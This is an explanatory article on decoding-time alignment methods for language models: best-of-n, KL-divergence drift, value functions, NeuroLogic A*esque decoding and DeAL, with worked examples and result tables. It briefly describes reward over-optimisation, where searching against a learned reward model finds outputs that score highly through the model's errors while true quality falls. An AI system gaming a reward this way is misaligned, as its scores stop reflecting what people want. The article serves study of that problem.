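# Lookahead, blockwise and tree-search decoding for aligning language models

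## Generating text as a search for high reward

Lookahead, blockwise and tree-search decoding steer a language model while it generates text. Decoding is the step that turns a model's probabilities into words. A model ordinarily produces one response. With these methods, a program has the model produce several possible continuations, scores them, drops the low-scoring ones and continues from the rest. The model that proposes the text, called the base model, stays frozen, so the methods steer the output only by choosing among its proposals.

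Search is used here mainly for alignment, which in this literature means getting responses to fit what people want, such as being helpful and harmless, staying under a length limit or containing certain words. Developers more often pursue alignment through training, typically reinforcement learning from human feedback. Huang, Sengupta and colleagues (2024) argue for an alternative in *DeAL* because preferences differ between users and change over time, every custom objective needs its own fine-tuned model, and training does not guarantee that a model will respect a principle when it generates text. Unlike training, which is done once, search requires extra compute for every request.

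### One token at a time

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens generated so far, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A decoding procedure picks one, appends it, and feeds the longer text back in, until it picks a special token that marks the end. The probability of a whole response $y$ of $T$ tokens is therefore a product:

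$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, a survey of these procedures, call the plainest one ancestral sampling: draw each token at random in proportion to its probability.

The possible responses to a prompt form a tree. The prompt is the root, each token is a branch, and each path down to an end token is one complete response. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) puts the number of possible outputs at roughly the vocabulary size raised to the power of the maximum length. *Solar Open Technical Report* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists vocabularies of 32,768 tokens for Mistral Large 2 and 200,019 for gpt-oss. For a response of 100 tokens, a short paragraph, that gives about $10^{451}$ paths with the smaller vocabulary and $10^{530}$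 with the larger. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to list.

The oldest search procedures look for the path with the highest probability. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step and never changes an earlier choice. Beam search keeps several unfinished responses at once. In the version that *Machine Translation Decoding beyond Beam Search* (2021) describes, it extends each of $k$ unfinished responses with its $k$ most probable next tokens and keeps the best $k$ of the resulting $k \times k$. With $k = 5$, it discards 20 of 25 candidates at each step. *Best-First Beam Search* (Meister, Vieira and Cotterell, 2020) describes this as breadth-first search with pruning, where pruning means dropping an unfinished response because its score so far is low.

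Probability is a poor objective to maximise. Welleck and colleagues cite a machine translation study in which an exact search for the most probable output often returned the empty string. They also borrow the example of a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. The single most probable result of 100 flips is 100 heads, even though a typical run contains many tails. Better search does not help if the score is wrong, and for alignment the score should reflect what people want from the response.

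### Reward and best-of-n

A reward model supplies such a score. It is a second model, usually trained on pairs of complete responses to the same prompt in which people marked the one they preferred, and it maps a prompt and a response to a number $r(x, y)$. (Some methods do without a separate reward model and use an implicit reward: the difference in log-probability that a preference-tuned model and its untuned version assign to the same text.)

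The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n, which samples $n$ complete responses independently from the base model, scores each, and returns the one with the highest reward. It is crude, but it works well enough to be the baseline that more sophisticated methods have to beat. Welleck and colleagues cite one evaluation in which best-of-1024 was competitive with a model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback. Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, put practical values of $n$ between 4 and 128, and say that matching the best trained models may take 1,000 to 60,000 samples.

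Besides requiring more computation, a large $n$ leads to over-optimisation, in which the measured reward keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. The reward model only approximates human judgement, so the more candidates a search compares, the more likely it is to find one that scores highly because of an error in the approximation. This problem affects any method that maximises a learned score.

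### Measuring drift from the base model

Researchers therefore track how far a search has moved the output away from what the base model would have produced. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Write $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the base model's distribution over responses and $\pi$ for the distribution that comes out of the search:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

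KL divergence from the base model is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms, and it is zero when the search changes nothing. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024) treat it as a proxy for both lost capability and over-optimisation. They compare only values under 10 nats because models show clear signs of overfitting to the reward beyond that. KL divergence is only a proxy because a search could improve the text while moving far from the base model, or spoil it while staying close.

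One can write down the ideal trade between reward and drift. If the aim is to maximise expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, the best possible distribution is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

so each response keeps its base probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. Sampling from this directly would require adding up the right-hand side over every path in the tree, which brings back the problem of size. Search methods only approximate the trade.

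For best-of-n, the drift is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, assuming that no two samples ever coincide or tie. Let $u$ be the share of the base model's output whose reward is no higher than that of a given response. For a single sample, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ samples, its density is $n u^{n-1}$, so the KL divergence is the average of $\log(n u^{n-1})$, or $\log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u]$. The average of $\log u$ under that density is $-1/n$, which gives the formula. The drift is about 1.84 nats for $n = 16$ and only 5.91 for $n = 1000$. It grows with the logarithm of the number of samples, which is one reason best-of-n does so well on plots of reward against KL.

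*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which several papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Best-of-n returns the good one with probability $1 - 2^{-n}$, so its KL divergence from the original model never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. The derivation fails because the same response can be drawn more than once, and a repeat adds nothing new to choose from.

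For long, open-ended responses the distinction hardly matters. Beirami and colleagues bound the error by $2n(n-1)\delta$, where $\delta$ is the probability of the single most likely response. At $n = 16$ the bound is $480\delta$, which is negligible if no response has more than a one-in-a-million chance. The distinction matters for prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", where the formula is already noticeably too high at around 20 samples. Later work adopts the correction. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) uses the expression as an upper bound, and Mudgal and colleagues extend it to block-by-block selection.

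The same paper bounds best-of-n's win rate against a single sample from the base model. This win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the best-of-n response, and it is at most $n/(n+1)$, or 94% for $n = 16$. The judge here is the same reward model that selects the response, so the bound does not indicate what a human reader would prefer.

### Scoring unfinished text

Best-of-n finishes every candidate before comparing any of them, so a bad response uses as much computation as a good one, even if it was clearly bad from the first sentence. To compare candidates sooner, a search needs a partial score, which is a score for an unfinished response, but many objectives do not provide one. Huang and colleagues consider whether half a response is harmless and under ten words, which often cannot be determined until the response is complete.

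The principled partial score is the value function. Mudgal and colleagues define it as the expected final reward when the base model completes the text from where it stands:

$$V(x, y_{\le t}) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x,\, y_{\le t})}\left[\, r(x, [y_{\le t}, z]) \,\right]$$

Here $y_{\le t}$ is the opening and $z$ is a random completion of it. At the end token, the value is the reward. Before that, the value of an opening is the average value of its one-token extensions, weighted by the base model's probabilities. This recursion gives one way to train a network, also called a prefix scorer, to predict the value. Because $V$ assumes that the base model samples the rest without further selection, a search that keeps selecting will usually do better than $V$ predicts.

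An opening can also be judged by its best completion rather than its average one. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) defines the value of an opening as the expected maximum reward from $N$ completions. This can rank openings differently from the average. If one opening's completions always score 5, and another's score 10 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, the averages are 5 and 1. But with 20 completions, the second opening's expected maximum is about 8.8, which makes it the better choice if the reward model can be trusted on the rare completions that score 10.

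In practice, a search may also use a rougher estimate, such as a check for required words or a reward model applied to text it was not designed to score. A heuristic is any function that estimates how promising an unfinished response is.

### The common loop

Nearly all the methods run the same loop:

1. Propose several continuations of the current text, using the base model.
2. Score each one.
3. Keep one or a few and discard the others.
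4. Continue from what remains, until the response ends.

*Best-of-Tails* (2026) calls sampling, evaluating and selecting candidates a standard framework for alignment at inference time, when a model is in use. Best-of-n performs these steps once, with whole responses as the candidates.

Much of the variation among these methods comes from three settings. The block length $M$ is the number of tokens generated between two selection steps. The search accepts or rejects each block, which some papers call a segment or chunk, as a unit. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes the trade-off for search units in general: smaller units allow more flexible guidance but produce a wider tree that requires more compute, while larger units shrink the tree but give less precise feedback. The search width $K$ is the number of candidates compared at one step. The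 lookahead depth $l$ is the number of further tokens generated only to judge a candidate and then discarded; increasing it improves the search's estimate of each candidate.

Greedy decoding has $M = 1$, the whole vocabulary as candidates and no lookahead. Best-of-n has $M$ equal to the length of the full response, $K = n$ and no lookahead, because each candidate is already complete. Between these extremes, a search that keeps one candidate per step generates $K(M + l)$ tokens for every $M$ tokens it adds to the response. For example, with ten single-token candidates and 32 tokens of lookahead for each, it generates 330 tokens to add one.

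### When the better opening is the worse choice

Whether lookahead is worth that much depends on how well early scores predict final ones. In an example from Sun and colleagues, early and final scores rank two responses to a request for help with hacking a bank account in the same order. The refusal scores 2.92 partway through and 8.19 at the end, while the compliant response scores −1.88 and then −0.50, so stopping the compliant response early would have lost nothing. But *TreeBoN* (2024) reports little correlation between a reward model's score for the first third of a long response and its score for the whole.

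An invented example shows how the ranking can flip. A user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets, and the base model proposes two openings, A ("Yes, you can take it") and B ("That depends on which tablets"). A reward model scores the openings alone, giving A a 2 because it sounds direct and B a 1 because it sounds evasive. Each opening has two possible completions.

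| Opening | Partial score | More likely completion | Less likely completion | Expected final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | "as often as you like" (80%), reward −1 | "now and then, but ask a pharmacist" (20%), reward 3 | −0.2 |
| B | 1 | names the types that interact (70%), reward 5 | trails off into generalities (30%), reward 1 | 3.8 |

Greedy selection keeps opening A, which has the higher partial score, and discards B. The base model then finishes the sentence, and the expected reward is $0.8 \times (-1) + 0.2 \times 3 = -0.2$. If the bad advice appears, the search can no longer return to B.

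Lookahead extends each opening with its most probable completion before judging it. The finished texts score −1 for A and 5 for B, so the search keeps B. If it instead samples one completion of each, it chooses wrongly only when A draws its good ending and B its weak one, which has probability $0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.06$. An accurate value function would also choose B, without generating any more text, because it would assign −0.2 to opening A and 3.8 to opening B.

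The depth of the lookahead also matters. "Yes, you can take it as often" is two words longer than opening A and still sounds fine, so a lookahead that stopped there could rank A highest.

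## NeuroLogic A*esque decoding and lookahead for required words

Lookahead is easiest to study when a program can check whether a response meets the goal, such as including particular words in a sentence. NeuroLogic A\*esque decoding is a method for this task that adapts A\*, a 1968 algorithm for finding the shortest path through a network.

### A* search

On a road map, the network consists of towns and the roads between them. A* keeps a list of open nodes, which are towns that it has found a route to but has not yet explored beyond. It ranks each open node $n$ by

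$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where $g(n)$ is the cost of the route so far and $h(n)$ is a heuristic estimate of the cost from there to the goal. At each step, A* takes the node with the lowest total off the list. If that node is the goal, the search ends. Otherwise, A* adds the node's neighbours to the list and repeats. The other nodes stay on the list, so if a promising route turns out badly, the search can go back to an earlier alternative.

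The straight-line distance to the goal is a suitable heuristic because no road is shorter. A heuristic that never overestimates the remaining distance is admissible, and with an admissible heuristic the first complete route that A* takes off the list is the shortest one. Suppose that route is 50 km long. Every node still on the list has an estimated total of at least 50 km, and because those totals are never too high, no route through any of them can be shorter than 50 km. If the heuristic could overestimate, a 45 km route might still be on the list with an estimated total of 55 km when the search stopped. A heuristic of zero is also admissible, but A* then explores many more nodes because the heuristic doesn't distinguish nodes near the goal from those far away.

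In text generation, a node is an unfinished response, and each step along a path adds a token. If the cost of a token is its negative log-probability, the path with the lowest total cost is the most probable text. Papers on decoding usually describe maximising a score instead of minimising a cost. An admissible heuristic then never underestimates the remaining score.

Researchers used A* for machine translation long before neural language models. Och, Ueffing and Ney (2001), in *An Efficient A\* Search Algorithm for Statistical Machine Translation*, translated Canadian parliamentary proceedings from French with a model built on word-to-word correspondences. They estimated how well a partial translation could end by multiplying the best possible probabilities for each French word not yet translated. This estimate is optimistic, and therefore admissible, because the best choices for separate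 words may not fit together.

The number of sentences A* could finish depended heavily on the heuristic. With a limit of one million partial translations, it finished 12% of 12-word sentences with no heuristic and 36% with the best admissible one. It finished 84% with a heuristic that was not strictly admissible, an estimate learned from failed first attempts. On the sentences it finished, A* always found the most probable translation, whereas a narrow beam search missed it for half of the 12-word sentences. But A* took 394 seconds per sentence at that length, while a beam wide enough to cut the misses to 4% took about 16 seconds.

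Best-first beam search, which Meister and colleagues proposed, combines the two approaches. It ranks unfinished texts of all lengths in one list, as A* does, but expands at most $k$ of any given length. It uses no heuristic. Adding a token never raises a text's log-probability, so the first finished text to reach the top of the list is the one that ordinary beam search with the same $k$ would return. This guarantee is weaker than that of A*, because beam search can miss the most probable text. The algorithm is faster than beam search because it calls the model less often. For German-to-English translation, it needed 169 calls per sentence instead of 229 with $k = 10$, and 1,168 instead of 9,770 with $k = 500$.

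### Required words as logic

Neither algorithm has a way to insist on particular words. Lu, West and colleagues (2020), in *NeuroLogic Decoding*, built a beam search that does. A user states the requirements as a logical formula in conjunctive normal form, which is a set of clauses that must all hold, each made up of alternatives joined by "or". For a sentence that must contain "car", "drive" and "snow" in some grammatical form, the formula might be

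$$(\text{car} \lor \text{cars}) \land (\text{drive} \lor \text{drives} \lor \text{drove} \lor \text{driving}) \land (\text{snow} \lor \text{snows})$$

Each term is true if its word or phrase occurs in the text. A "not" in front of a term bans that word or phrase, so a recipe generator can require "steak" or "beef" and ban "beans".

For each clause, the program tracks whether the text satisfies it and whether that can still change. A clause that requires "car" or "cars" is permanently satisfied once either word appears. A clause that bans a word is satisfied until that word appears, after which it is permanently violated.

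At each step, the model scores every possible next token for each of the $k$ unfinished sentences. NeuroLogic then narrows these candidates to $k$ again:

1. Prune. Discard candidates that have broken a clause irreparably. Of the rest, keep only those that are both among the $\alpha$ most probable and in the top $\beta$ for the number of clauses satisfied.
2. Group. Sort the survivors by which clauses they have permanently satisfied.
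3. Select. Take the best candidate from each group in turn until there are $k$.

Grouping prevents the easy words from crowding out the hard ones. If the search kept only the $k$ highest scores, the beam could fill with fluent sentences that all contained "car" and had no natural place left for "snow". At the end, NeuroLogic returns the highest-scoring sentence among those that satisfy the most clauses, so the output can still lack a required word.

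Lu, West and colleagues tested NeuroLogic on CommonGen, a benchmark that supplies a few everyday concepts and asks for a plausible sentence containing all of them. With GPT-2 fine-tuned for the task, coverage, the average percentage of the concepts that appear, was 82.2% under ordinary beam search and 97.7% under NeuroLogic. Without fine-tuning, NeuroLogic raised coverage from about 8% to 96%. The number of model calls grows with sentence length and beam size, as in ordinary beam search, but not with the number of required words. An earlier method, constrained beam search, ran a separate beam for every combination of satisfied requirements, or 32 beams for five words.

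NeuroLogic scores a candidate using only the text so far. It can give partial credit for an unfinished phrase, so "The boy climbs an apple" earns half credit towards "apple tree". But it gives no credit for a word that merely makes a required word more likely later.

### Estimating whether a missing word will appear

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroLogic A\*esque Decoding*, added that credit. They kept NeuroLogic's pruning and grouping but changed the score. Leaving out the partial credit for phrases, which they set to zero on CommonGen, the score of a candidate is

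$$f(y_{\le t}) = \log p(y_{\le t} \mid x) + \lambda_2 \max_{a} \log P(a \text{ appears within the next } \ell \text{ tokens})$$

where $a$ ranges over the words still missing and $\lambda_2$ sets the weight of the estimate. The first term corresponds to the cost so far in A*, and the second to the heuristic.

To estimate $P$, the program extends the candidate by $\ell$ tokens with the model and takes the highest probability that the model assigned to the missing word at any of those positions. The word does not have to appear in the continuation. If the model generated "through the rain" but gave "snow" a probability of 0.3 at the last position, the estimate is at least 0.3. Only the most likely missing word counts, so a candidate's score is no higher when two missing words are likely.

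Lu and colleagues compared four ways of producing the continuation. Greedy lookahead produces a single continuation by taking the most probable token at each step. Soft lookahead also produces one continuation, but it feeds the model a weighted average of all token embeddings at each step instead of a single token. A temperature controls the weights. At zero, soft lookahead is the same as greedy lookahead, and at very high temperatures all tokens count equally. Beam lookahead runs a small beam search for $\ell$ steps and returns several high-probability continuations. Sampled lookahead draws several continuations at random, which can reach less obvious ones. When there are several continuations, the candidate gets the score of the best one.

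### Two steps of a sentence

In an example from Lu and colleagues, the required words are "car", "drive" and "snow", and the unfinished sentence is "I drive my car during the". The model gives "summer" a probability of 0.4 and "winter" 0.2. The other probabilities below are invented. The search keeps two candidates per step, uses greedy lookahead and sets $\lambda_2$ to 0.25, the value Lu and colleagues used with the fine-tuned model. The search counts log-probabilities from the word after "the".

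| Step | Text after "during the" | Log-probability | Continuation | Best chance of "snow" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | summer | −0.92 | on the road | 0.001 | −2.64 |
| 1 | winter | −1.61 | through the snow | 0.5 | −1.78 |
| 1 | snow | −4.61 | not needed | already present | −4.61 |
| 2 | winter through | −2.81 | the snow | 0.5 | −2.99 |
| 2 | winter months | −3.00 | when it is cold | 0.01 | −4.15 |
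| 2 | snow. | −5.52 | not needed | already present | −5.52 |

In the first step, "summer" and "winter" belong to one group because both sentences contain "car" and "drive" but not "snow". The third candidate, "snow", forms its own group because its sentence contains all three words. The search keeps the best candidate from each group, "winter" and "snow", and drops "summer". Without lookahead, "summer" would have ranked first in its group.

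In the second step, the search extends both remaining candidates. "Winter through" and "winter months" are almost equally probable, but the lookahead puts their scores more than a point apart. The search keeps "winter through" and the finished sentence "I drive my car during the snow."

If the model goes on to write "the" (probability 0.8), "snow" (0.5) and a full stop (0.7), the winter sentence ends with a log-probability of −4.09, which is higher than −5.52, so the search returns "I drive my car during the winter through the snow." Without lookahead, the search would probably have returned the sentence about driving "during the snow", which also contains every required word but reads badly.

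### Results with and without lookahead

The CommonGen results show much the same pattern. The table compares NeuroLogic with the version that adds greedy lookahead. BLEU measures how much the output overlaps with human-written reference texts, and the ratings are on a three-point scale.

| Task | Coverage (%) | BLEU | Overall human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonGen, fine-tuned GPT-2 | 97.7 → 97.8 | 26.7 → 28.2 | 2.50 → 2.59 |
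| CommonGen, GPT-2 without fine-tuning | 96.7 → 97.1 | 24.7 → 28.6 | 2.50 → 2.70 |
| English-to-German translation with set terminology | 95.1 → 95.8 | 26.5 → 26.7 | not rated |
| Describing a table of data, GPT-2 fine-tuned on 0.1% of the training set | 97.6 → 100.0 | 47.6 → 49.2 | not rated |
| Writing a question from keywords, GPT-2 without fine-tuning | 90.6 → 100.0 | 11.2 → 14.7 | 2.51 → 2.76 |

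Lookahead helped most where the model had little or no training for the task. In the data-description task, 0.1% of the training set is about five examples. On CommonGen, raters even preferred GPT-2's output without fine-tuning (2.70) to the best fine-tuned result (2.60).

Question writing was the hardest case, because the formula also required a question word at the start and an auxiliary verb soon after. Given "controversial", "aspect" and "imperialism", NeuroLogic produced "Whose imperialism is it, anyway?", a fluent question that left out two of the three keywords. With lookahead, it produced "What is the most controversial aspect of imperialism?"

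Some of the differences are too small to mean much. Each human rating comes from 100 outputs with three raters apiece, and the raters agreed only moderately (0.44 for overall quality on CommonGen and 0.30 on questions, where 1 is perfect agreement). The gap of 0.09 in the first row is therefore weak evidence, though the gaps of 0.20 and 0.25 are more convincing. Lu and colleagues report that lookahead helps translation most when a sentence has two or more required terms, with term use rising from 93.7% to 96.5%. But there were only 36 such sentences, so if each had two terms, the gain is about two terms in total.

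On CommonGen's validation set, performance with greedy lookahead improved up to a depth of about 5 to 7 tokens and then declined, which Lu and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of estimating further ahead. A longer continuation also gives every candidate more chances to reach the missing word, which probably makes the estimate less useful for choosing between candidates. The best depth depends on the task. Tuning led to 5 tokens for CommonGen, 7 for data description and 35 for translation. Translation may benefit from the greater depth because the source sentence makes the rest of the translation easier to predict. Huang and colleagues later used 32 tokens on CommonGen with newer models, raising the share of sentences with every keyword from 62% to 80% for one of them.

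The choice among the four kinds of lookahead mattered less. Beam lookahead scored slightly higher in the human ratings on CommonGen, and soft lookahead did slightly better than greedy if its temperature was well chosen. Wider beams helped up to a width of 11. Greedy lookahead was the fastest, which matters because A\*esque decoding took 19.24 seconds per sentence, compared with 2.04 for NeuroLogic.

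Lookahead also helped when there were no required words. For short stories, Lu and colleagues replaced the missing-word estimate with the log-probability of the continuation, so the search favoured words with likely continuations. Adding beam lookahead to beam search raised the overall rating from 2.32 to 2.63. Using greedy lookahead to adjust the probabilities in top-$k$ sampling, which draws each token at random from the $k$ most probable, raised it from 2.15 to 2.47.

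### What is lost from A*

A\*esque decoding adds the score so far to an estimate of the future score, as A\* does, but it lacks A\*'s guarantee that the first finished path is the best.

One reason is that the heuristic is not admissible. An admissible heuristic never underestimates a candidate, but this one can, because the lookahead considers only one or a handful of the possible continuations and may miss the best. In the example, "summer" scored badly because its greedy continuation was "on the road", although the model could also have written "summer but never in the snow". The heuristic can also overestimate a candidate, because it ignores how improbable the words leading up to the missing one are and counts only one missing word. It therefore gives no reliable bound on how well a candidate can end.

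An admissible heuristic would not restore the guarantee, because the search keeps only $k$ candidates and cannot return to the others. Suppose $k = 1$ and there are two openings. The first has an estimated final score of −1, but its best completion scores −5. The second has an estimate of −3, which is exact. Neither estimate is too low, so both are admissible. A* would explore the first opening until its total fell below −3, then go back to the second. A search that keeps one candidate would already have discarded the second. Meister and colleagues similarly warn that their own algorithm is equivalent to beam search without a heuristic, but that a heuristic may push texts off the beam that would otherwise have stayed.

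As a result, when NeuroLogic A\*esque returns a sentence without "snow", a good sentence with "snow" may still exist. Exact search is not a realistic alternative. Lu and colleagues cite a proof that choosing the next token by its optimal future cost is NP-complete, meaning no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general.

Losing the guarantee does not necessarily make the text worse. When Meister and colleagues added a heuristic that favoured longer translations, the search often did not find the output that beam search would have returned under the same scoring function, but BLEU scores appeared to improve.

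In practice, the method is also limited to requirements that the user can write as a logical formula about words. This is easy for "contains the word snow" but not for "is harmless".

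## DeAL and lookahead with reward models

DeAL (decoding-time alignment) extends lookahead to goals that a list of required words cannot express. It scores each candidate by generating a continuation and rating the resulting text with any function that returns a number, such as a word count or a reward model. Huang and colleagues, from Amazon and the University of Southern California, released it as a preprint in 2024 and tested it with both types of function.

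### The prompt as a starting point

DeAL treats text generation as a search through the tree of possible responses and splits the reward into two parts. The task reward measures how well the response does its job, for example whether a summary is accurate. The alignment reward measures an additional requirement, such as a limit of ten words. The search uses only the alignment reward, so the quality of the summary depends on the base model.

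The search starts from a prompt that can contain the task instruction, the input (such as an article to summarise) and an alignment prompt (such as "use no more than 10 words"). The alignment prompt changes which tokens the base model proposes. Users can leave it out if the requirement is confidential or hard to put into words. Huang and colleagues treat the alignment prompt as a search setting, like the lookahead depth, and chose its wording by hand after trying a few versions.

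### Choosing the next token

The vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens, too many to look ahead from each one. At every step, DeAL therefore does the following:

1. Take the $k$ most probable next tokens.
2. Extend the text after each of them by $l$ more tokens, always taking the most probable one.
3. Score each extended text with the heuristic $h$.
4. Add the token with the highest combined score to the response, and discard the extensions.

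The combined score is

$$c(y_t) = \log P(y_{1:t} \mid p) + \lambda\, h(y_{1:t+l},\, p)$$

where $p$ is the prompt, $y_{1:t}$ is the text up to and including the candidate token, and $y_{1:t+l}$ is the same text with its lookahead.

A larger weight $\lambda$ lets the search accept less probable tokens if they lead to better outcomes. Suppose $h$ is 1 if the extended text meets a requirement and 0 otherwise. A token with probability 0.5 whose continuation fails scores $\log 0.5 = -0.69$. A token with probability 0.05 whose continuation succeeds scores $-3.00 + \lambda$, so the search picks it over the first if $\lambda$ is above about 2.3. With $\lambda = 0$, DeAL is the same as greedy decoding. The preprint does not give the values of $\lambda$ used in the experiments, which makes them harder to reproduce.

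Taking the exponential of the score gives the text's probability multiplied by $e^{\lambda h}$. This has the same form as the distribution that optimally trades reward against KL divergence, with $\lambda$ in place of $1/\beta$. But DeAL always takes the highest-scoring token instead of sampling, and it scores each token using a single greedy continuation instead of all possible continuations.

### What remains of A*

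At each step, the search in the DeAL experiments adds the best of the $k$ tokens and never returns to the others. Huang and colleagues say that DeAL uses A\* search, but A\* can go back to an earlier alternative, so the label fits DeAL's scoring better than its search. The framework also allows beam search or sampling at this step, but Huang and colleagues left such combinations for future work. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) more aptly lists DeAL among methods that combine explicit rewards with lookahead search.

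When the search keeps only one text, its scoring is also less like that of A\*. All $k$ candidates share the same earlier tokens, so the probability of those tokens adds the same amount to every score, and of the probabilities, only the new token's affects the choice. In A\*, the cost of the path so far matters because the search compares paths that may have split many steps earlier.

With a yes-or-no requirement, such as "contains every keyword", $h$ is 0 for every candidate as long as no continuation contains all the keywords, so DeAL adds the most probable token, as greedy decoding would. If it then reaches a token whose greedy continuation contains them all, and $\lambda$ is large enough, it picks that token. At the next step, the most probable token is the next one in that continuation, and its lookahead still contains every keyword. No other candidate can score higher, so DeAL follows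 the continuation to the end. By this reasoning, the finished sentence departs from greedy decoding at one token at most.

One published example does not fit the rule as written. When asked for a sentence with "field", "look" and "stand", a model produced "The field is beautiful today" from the prompt alone and "A field full of flowers looks beautiful" with DeAL. The second sentence still lacks "stand", so the search should have kept the greedy sentence. Either the experiment differed from the written rule in some detail or the first sentence did not come from greedy decoding.

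With a reward model, the scores of the candidates nearly always differ, so DeAL can depart from the most probable token at any step.

### Keywords and ten-word summaries

The keyword experiment used CommonGen, with three to five keywords per sentence. DeAL considered ten candidate tokens per step and looked ahead 32 tokens. The heuristic scored a text 1 if it contained every keyword in some grammatical form and 0 otherwise. Huang and colleagues tested three small models trained to follow instructions, and every prompt asked for the keywords. The table shows the results for the prompt alone and with DeAL added.

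| Model | Average share of keywords included | Share of sentences with every keyword |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | 0.88 → 0.94 | 0.62 → 0.80 |
| MPT-7B-Instruct | 0.91 → 0.96 | 0.71 → 0.85 |
| Dolly-v2-3B | 0.65 → 0.79 | 0.30 → 0.51 |

Dolly, the weakest model, gained the most, and Falcon with DeAL did better than MPT without it. But Dolly still left out at least one keyword in about half of its sentences. If none of the ten candidate tokens leads to a complete set of keywords, a yes-or-no heuristic scores them all the same and can't help the search choose between them.

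Huang and colleagues saw no problems with grammar, so they did not report ratings of the sentences. The experiment therefore does not show whether DeAL made the sentences less natural, which Lu and colleagues did check for their method. DeAL also examined ten continuations at every step, while the model given only the prompt did not get several attempts per sentence.

For the second experiment, they asked Falcon and MPT to summarise news articles from the XSUM dataset in at most ten words. They used the 176 test articles that had a human-written summary within this limit, so that the limit was achievable. The search compared five candidate tokens, again with 32 tokens of lookahead, and $h$ measured whether the summary kept to the limit. Because the limit is separate from the task of summarising, they could also run DeAL without mentioning the limit in the prompt.

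| Model and method | Within ten words | Faithful to the article | Relevance (1–5) | Coherence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, limit in prompt | 0.16 | 0.79 | 4.21 | 4.72 |
| Falcon, DeAL only | 0.44 | 0.48 | 4.15 | 4.45 |
| Falcon, both | 0.73 | 0.72 | 4.04 | 4.66 |
| MPT, limit in prompt | 0.03 | 0.86 | 4.66 | 4.93 |
| MPT, DeAL only | 0.53 | 0.79 | 4.34 | 4.83 |
| MPT, both | 0.53 | 0.86 | 4.31 | 4.97 |

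Prompting with a length instruction alone rarely produced a short enough summary. DeAL without the instruction produced many more, but only 48% of Falcon's summaries were then faithful to the article. Huang and colleagues found that without the instruction the models tend to write longer summaries, and the five most probable tokens often include no good way to begin a short one, so the search has to choose among poor options. For an article about a poet born in 1714, Falcon with DeAL alone wrote "1714-died poet's work to be recreated in Strathnaver", which meets the limit but gives his year of birth as his year of death. With both DeAL and the instruction, it wrote "Wall hanging to celebrate Rob Donn's life and work", which is correct.

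Huang and colleagues found no statistically significant loss of quality when they used DeAL with the prompt rather than the prompt alone. However, most of the average ratings are consistent with a sample of about 29 summaries per method, and a test on so few could easily miss a real loss. For instance, MPT's relevance fell from 4.66 to 4.31. Huang and colleagues say that some decline is perhaps to be expected, since a shorter summary is more likely to leave out something important. They also had ChatGPT rate the summaries, but its ratings agreed poorly with the human ones (below 0.13, where 1 is perfect agreement), so they reported the human ratings in their main results.

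### Harmlessness and helpfulness

No program can check directly whether a response is harmless, so Huang and colleagues trained reward models to estimate it. They started from OPT-125M, a language model with only 125 million parameters, and used HH-RLHF, a dataset of paired responses that people had compared for helpfulness or harmlessness. They trained one reward model on the harmlessness comparisons, a second on the helpfulness comparisons, and a joint model on both.

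People then rated MPT-7B-Instruct's responses to three sets of prompts: HarmfulQ, which contains only malicious requests, and two sets from HH-RLHF, one aimed at harmlessness and the other at helpfulness. Human ratings matter because over-optimisation is a particular risk with a reward model this small.

| Method | Harmless on HarmfulQ | Harmless on HH-RLHF | Helpful on HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
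| Base model | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Safety prompt | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Beam search, reranked for harmlessness | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Beam search, reranked for helpfulness | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| DeAL, harmlessness reward | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| DeAL, helpfulness reward | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| DeAL, joint reward | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The preprint does not report how many prompts the raters judged, but every fraction in this table is a multiple of 1/30, which suggests 30 prompts per set. (In a related experiment with weighted rewards, two fractions are not multiples of 1/30, but both match a sample of 29.) With 30 prompts, a gap of less than about 0.25 between two methods could easily be due to chance when the scores are near one half. The joint reward's advantage over the safety prompt in helpfulness, 0.67 against 0.60, would be a difference of two responses. Its advantage on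 HarmfulQ, 1.00 against 0.63, is much more convincing, though 30 harmless responses out of 30 are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10%.

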